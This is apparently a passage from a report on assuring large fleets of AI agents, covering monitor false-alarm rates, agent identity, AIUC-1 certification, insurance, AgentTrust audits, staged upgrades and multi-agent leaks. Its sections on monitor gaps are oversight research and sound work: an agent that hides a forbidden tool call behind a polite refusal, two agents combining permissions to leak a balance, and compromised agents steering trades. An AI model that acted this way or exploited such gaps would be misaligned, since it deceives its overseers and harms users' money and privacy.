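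Mohsenzadegan and colleagues say that VeriWeave checks the rules an organisation chose to write down, not whether the organisation complies with the law. Some legal duties convert well into checkable rules, such as a ban on sending secret data outside or a requirement for approval before a change. Human oversight under Article 14 converts only in part, since a program can confirm that someone approved a payment but not that they understood it. Article 9's requirement that the remaining risk be acceptable doesn't convert at all, because a person has to decide how much harm is acceptable before a program has anything to check.

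## Can these methods cover very large numbers of agents?

A failure rate that seems acceptable for one agent can produce many violations when millions are deployed. Suppose ten million agents each take 20 actions a day and break a rule once in a million actions. Each agent would break a rule about once in 137 years, but together they would commit about 200 violations a day.

Ten million agents is a realistic number. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts for Muse, Meta's personal agent, in a month and a half. Fewer use it regularly. *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said about 25% of the people who created a Muse use it every day. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports that more than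 3 million people prompt it at least once a week. If 2.5 million agents (25% of 10 million) are active each day, the rates above would produce 50 violations a day.

If a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate checks every action of the ten million agents, it raises about 2 million false alarms a day. A reviewer who needs three minutes for each can check 160 in an eight-hour day, so the operator needs 12,500 reviewers on duty every day. Even if the monitor catches 95% of the violations, only about one alarm in 10,500 is real. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured for Claude Code's classifier, the operator would still need 5,000 reviewers. For 100 reviewers to be enough, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.008%.

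Reviewing a random sample takes less work, because the sample needed to show that the rate of rule-breaking is below a given limit doesn't grow with the number of agents. But an operator with more agents usually wants a lower limit. Showing that fewer than one action in a million breaks a rule takes a sample of about 3 million actions, none of which break it. Ten million agents produce that many actions in 22 minutes, but reviewers would need 18,750 working days to check them.

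An average can also hide a badly affected group. If all 200 violations come from 10,000 agents with the same faulty setting, those agents break the rule once in 1,000 actions, and each of their users sees a violation about every 50 days. To find that group, the operator has to know how its agents differ.

### Identity, authority, version and owner

After a violation, a bank or an investigator needs to know four things about the agent:

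- its identity, to distinguish its actions from those of its user and of other agents;
- its authority, meaning who gave it permission and for what;
- its version, meaning the whole deployment;
- its owner, who can stop it and answer for the damage.

Many agents don't have an identity of their own. In August 2026, NIST's *Back to the Future* criticised the common practice of giving an agent the user's own password. If an agent uses that password to pay a plumber from the user's bank account, the bank can't tell whether the user or the agent made the payment. Companies can use existing standards to identify their own agents, but a bank has little control over how a customer's personal agent identifies itself.

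NIST's work on this is at an early stage. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, were still asking whether an agent should have a fixed identity or a new one for each task. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) followed the August post in October. The practices recommended in August differ in what they can contribute to assurance:

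| Practice | Example for the assistant | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Give each agent its own identifier, tied to its user or operator. | The bank's record names Alice's assistant, not Alice. | Tracing a violation |
| Require proof that the sender holds the agent's secret key. | A thief can't pay anyone with a stolen access token alone. | Tracing, and keeping outsiders out |
| Use credentials that expire soon. | The assistant can't pay anyone after its access expires. | A claim about behaviour |
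| Limit each credential to narrow permissions. | The assistant can transfer up to $70 to the plumber and nothing else. | A claim about behaviour |
| Reduce authority each time one agent delegates to another. | A booking agent can't spend more than the assistant allowed it. | A claim about behaviour |

An identifier makes a violation traceable but doesn't make it less likely. Expiry dates and narrow permissions can support an exact claim, because a service that enforces them blocks forbidden actions regardless of the model's output. However, a reader commenting on NIST's post points out that permissions control what an agent can access, not what it does with that access. For example, an assistant with permission to email the plumber can still send him the user's bank balance.

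An agent's identity can also help show which evidence applies to it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) proposes a short-lived identity tied to a signature of the agent's current code and model. Services would recheck this identity before each critical operation. An altered agent would lose access until somebody approved the new version. This works less well if the operator rents the model from a provider that can change it without notice.

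Users create further versions by connecting their agents to different apps. Ten optional connections allow 1,024 sets of tools, each of which is a separate deployment. A payment cap that the bank enforces holds for all of them, but a leak rate measured with one set may not hold for another. The operator should therefore at least test the most common sets and the riskiest ones, such as those that combine email with bank records.

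### What an AIUC-1 certificate covers

A company that buys agents from many vendors may ask for certificates instead of examining every agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched a certification scheme for agents called AIUC-1 in 2025. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. An auditor examines the vendor's evidence once a year, and AIUC tests the agent every quarter.

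According to *AIUC-1 Explained*, a guide by the security vendor Mindgard, the AIUC-1 tests include more than 5,000 adversarial scenarios, which AIUC updates quarterly. Sensiba, a firm with provisional approval to audit under the scheme, calls AIUC-1 the most technically grounded certification available for agents and says an auditor must review production code, settings and logs. Sensiba sells these audits, so its ranking needs independent support, but a buyer can check whether a particular audit included that review.

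The scheme concentrates more roles in one company than certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems:

| Role | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the requirements | ISO and IEC | AIUC |
| Approves the auditors | Accreditation bodies | AIUC |
| Chooses what to certify | The organisation | The vendor |
| Examines documents and records | A certification body | An auditor the vendor chooses |
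| Tests the agent | Nobody has to | AIUC |
| Issues the certificate | The certification body | AIUC |
| Sells related insurance | Not part of the scheme | AIUC |

ISO/IEC (2025) published a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. AIUC's auditors answer to AIUC. Schellman, the first of them, collects audit evidence, while AIUC does the testing and issues the certificate. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC also helps vendors find and fix gaps before the audit, and the process typically takes four to eight weeks. This may well improve the agents, but it means AIUC helps prepare the systems it then judges.

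Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that inflated certificates would cost them money, because AIUC would bear losses on the agents it insures. Mindgard reports, however, that AIUC earns commission on policies from a partner insurer, and this incentive is weaker if the partner bears most of the losses.

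An AIUC-1 certificate covers only the agents, tools and data flows the vendor chose to include, and AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". Zeltser advises buyers to ask which model versions the audit covered and to request the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He also recommends looking closely at the evidence for the safety and society controls, some of which a vendor can meet with documents alone.

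A certificate also doesn't establish a failure rate. Suppose an agent passed 5,000 independent attack scenarios without a failure. With 95% confidence, at most 0.06% of similar attacks would succeed. If one in 1,000 of the 200 million daily actions involved such an attack, that bound would still allow up to 120 successful attacks a day. Real attackers would also look for scenarios that the test didn't cover.

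AIUC itself has recommended more than a general certificate for high-risk uses in finance. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC asked for a documented conclusion about each deployment, independent validation and periodic renewal. A bank that follows this advice would use the vendor's certificate as one piece of evidence and also test the agent with the bank's own tools and permissions.

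### Insurance and failures on the same day

An insurer can set terms that a certificate doesn't include, such as a payment cap or a duty to report every change of model. To set a price, the insurer needs to estimate how often agents will cause losses and how large those losses will be.

Insuring these agents is harder than it looks from the average loss, because many of them run on the same model. If each of the 200 daily violations costs $200, the losses come to $14.6 million a year, or $1.46 per user. But if a faulty update makes 1% of the agents send one wrong payment of $200, the insurer faces $20 million of losses in a day, more than in a normal year.

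The insurer therefore has a reason to set terms for how the operator releases updates. If the operator caps each agent's total payments at $500 a day, ten million agents can lose at most $5 billion in a day. If the operator first releases an update to 1% of the agents, the new version can lose at most $50 million a day. These limits hold even if nobody can estimate how likely a faulty update is, as long as the cap doesn't depend on the update.

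Insurance can cover the loss from a wrong transfer, but it can't make a bank balance private again after an agent has emailed it to someone. It is evidence that an agent complies only to the extent that the insurer has examined the agent and will lose money if it fails.

### Testing an agent against its declared abilities

Testing large numbers of agents by hand is expensive, but software can generate some tests from each agent's own description. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) presents AgentTrust, an open-source tool that does this. The tool starts from an agent card, a document that lists the agent's skills so that other agents know what to delegate to it.

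To test an agent that looks up current weather, AgentTrust might use three kinds of request. The agent should answer a request for the weather in Paris and refuse a request to schedule a meeting. The third kind, such as asking how much snow Boston got last winter, sounds like a weather question but isn't about current conditions. Red Hat found that violations cluster around such near misses.

A language model scores each reply, and AgentTrust adjusts the score using the record of tool calls. Using a declared tool for a question outside the agent's scope halves the score for that question. Using an undeclared tool in any test reduces the agent's whole trust score to zero. Checking the tool calls can catch an agent that uses a forbidden tool and then politely refuses the request, which the reply alone would not show.

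The audit tests whether the agent matches its description, not whether its abilities are acceptable, so an agent that openly declares unlimited access to a bank account could pass. Red Hat also acknowledges that the model judging the replies may share the agent's blind spots, that the tests cover only single exchanges, and that agents with dozens of tools are harder to assess. It gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

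Simulation before release can test more specific rules. In Tuan and Sanyal's *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), the operator defines an agent's permitted actions, subject areas, safety rules, legal constraints and level of independence. Software then generates test scenarios from a structured description of the industry and its regulations. For example, if a law requires a report on transactions above $10,000, the software creates cases just above and below that amount. The process produces a certificate for one version of the agent, with a verdict of "approved", "conditional" or "rejected".

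In a pilot with 1,800 scenarios, this method covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for scenarios based on imagined types of user. It didn't do reliably better than asking a language model for scenarios directly. Because more than half the requirements remained uncovered, a clean result would not show how the agent handles them.

Tuan and Sanyal also describe a test at a Vietnamese bank, where an agent checked new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. The agent ran in shadow mode, processing real cases without its answers having any effect. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches. The simulation then showed that the cause was a faulty name-conversion rule, which dropped the accents from Vietnamese letters. A general test of the language model would probably not have found the fault, because it was in the software around the model.

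### When should a certificate lapse?

A certificate with a fixed renewal date can stay valid after changes have made its evidence out of date. A developer who releases weekly produces about 13 new versions between quarterly tests. The changes that void claims in a safety case, such as a new model, prompt or tool, should also suspend the matching claims in a certificate. If the operator only removes a permission, a claim about what the agent cannot reach still holds.

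A certificate can also become outdated even if the agent stays the same. If researchers publish a new attack, earlier tests no longer support a claim about the attacks users now face. The developer should at least test the agent against the new attack before the certificate continues to cover that claim.

Repeating a full audit for every weekly release would be slow, so an operator needs a cheaper way to decide which updates to admit. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested staged upgrades on a simulated robot arm. Applied to the payments assistant, their procedure would look like this:

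1. Check that the new version works with the existing software, stays within its permissions, behaves acceptably and can still be stopped or rolled back.
2. Test it in a sandbox.
3. Run it in shadow mode on the requests that the old version is handling.
4. Activate it only if the results meet thresholds set beforehand.
5. Monitor it in use, and restore the old version if problems appear.

The initial checks accepted all 18 good upgrades and blocked 18 of 24 faulty ones, leaving six to be caught later. Shadow mode exposed 40% of the faults that sandbox tests had missed, and rollback succeeded in 79.8% of the cases where conditions changed after activation.

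The researchers then compared staged upgrades with immediate replacement and with no upgrades at all, over six rounds:

| Method | Tasks completed, last round | Unsafe version activated, last round | Policy violations, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No upgrades | 65.5% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Immediate replacement | 72.9% | 60% | 28.2% |
| Staged upgrades | 67.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

Staged upgrades kept only about a quarter of the improvement in task completion, though this fraction is uncertain because results varied widely between trials. The observed rate of zero comes from 15 trials, so the true rate could be as high as 18% at 95% confidence. The researchers also built the faulty upgrades to match the four kinds of problem that their checks look for, so the checks may miss faults more often in real updates.

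Shadow mode is also limited for agents that act over many steps. If the new version proposes paying one plumber and the old version pays another, every later message reflects the old version's choice. The operator can compare the two versions' next actions but can't see how the new version would have finished the task.

A gradual release fills this gap with limited risk. Suppose an update raises the violation rate from one in a million actions to one in 10,000. Across ten million agents, violations would rise from 200 to 20,000 a day. Among the first 1% of agents to receive the update, they would rise from 2 to 200 a day. An operator could notice that increase within hours if a program can check the rule. For the data rule, the operator would still have to find the leaks before counting them.

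### Two compliant agents can break a shared rule

Even a valid certificate for every agent doesn't show that the agents are safe together. Suppose Ana and Ben share a bank account and want their household to pay any one recipient at most $500 a day. Each has an assistant with its own daily cap of $500 per recipient. Ana's assistant pays the plumber $300, and Ben's, which has no record of that payment, pays him another $300 the same day. Both assistants have stayed within their caps, but the household has paid $600.

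Proving that each assistant pays the plumber at most $500 a day guarantees only that together they pay at most $1,000. To guarantee the household's limit, Ana and Ben could cap each assistant at $250, but then neither assistant could pay a $300 bill alone. The bank could instead keep one total for both assistants, and check and update it in a single step.

The information a group of agents can leak is harder to add up than the money it can spend. Suppose Ana's assistant may read bank records but can't email strangers, while Ben's may email strangers but can't read bank records. A plumber asks Ben's assistant whether the household can afford a $2,000 repair. Ben's assistant asks Ana's, which replies that the balance is $9,400, and Ben's assistant forwards the reply to the plumber. Each assistant used only its own permissions, but together they leaked the balance.

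Reducing authority at each delegation would not prevent this leak, because neither assistant exceeded its authority. The message has to carry the label "bank data" so that a gate can block the email. FORGE can track such dependencies across agents if it intercepts all their messages. If different companies run the two assistants, they would have to agree on labels and trust each other to preserve them.

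Attackers can exploit the same connections. Red Hat cites an attack in which compromised agents steered assistants into unauthorised financial trades. Testing every combination in advance isn't feasible, since ten million agents form about 50 trillion pairs and even more groups of three.

Limits at shared services are more practical because they apply to the combined effect of many agents. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that demand for Muse led Meta to ask Stripe, a payments company, to raise credit limits. The total can reach such a limit even if every purchase was correct. A bank or payment company can see totals that no single agent can, but it can't tell from them whether users wanted the purchases.

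### The cost of checking every action

Fixed rules run fast enough to apply to every action. Tuan and Sanyal cite an enforcement time below one millisecond for Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. The table covers 200 million actions a day. It uses one millisecond per action for a program and assumes one second for a language model and three minutes for a person.

| What checks every action | Time per action | Total per day |
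|---|---|---|
| A program with fixed rules | 1 millisecond | 56 hours of computing |
| A language model | 1 second | 56,000 hours of computing |
| A person | 3 minutes | 10 million hours of work |

An operator can reduce the work for the language model and human reviewers by first filtering actions with a program. Suppose the program finds that only one action in 50 is an email to an unapproved address. The language model then has to judge 4 million emails a day instead of 200 million actions. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it raises 40,000 false alarms a day, and the operator needs 250 reviewers instead of 12,500. The filter doesn't miss any violations of the data rule, because only emails to unapproved addresses can break it.

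Checks on upgrades add little to these totals, because upgrades are much rarer than actions. Qin and colleagues found that checking an upgrade took about 7 milliseconds in a simple simulation and 2 to 5 seconds in one that modelled physical movement. Running the tests took most of that time, so upgrades to an agent with long tasks would take longer to check.

Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts for unauthorised internet access is the strongest evidence that an operator can examine records on this scale. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would have taken people 57,500 working days at three minutes per transcript. However, the search doesn't establish how many incidents it missed.

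There is much less evidence about how often personal agents break their rules. According to Сизов, Zuckerberg cited people's willingness to connect Muse to their email and calendars as a sign that they trust its security. Users' trust doesn't show how often an agent follows its rules, and most users would not notice a violation that happens once in a million actions.

Better privacy could make the rate harder to measure. Zuckerberg also said that a planned version, Muse Confidential VM, would prevent even Meta from viewing users' content. Meta's reviewers could then no longer read a random sample of runs without users' consent. Meta could run the gate and the monitor inside the protected machine, use attestation to show that they were running, and release only counts of alarms. It would still need volunteers to share their records to find out how many violations the monitor misses.
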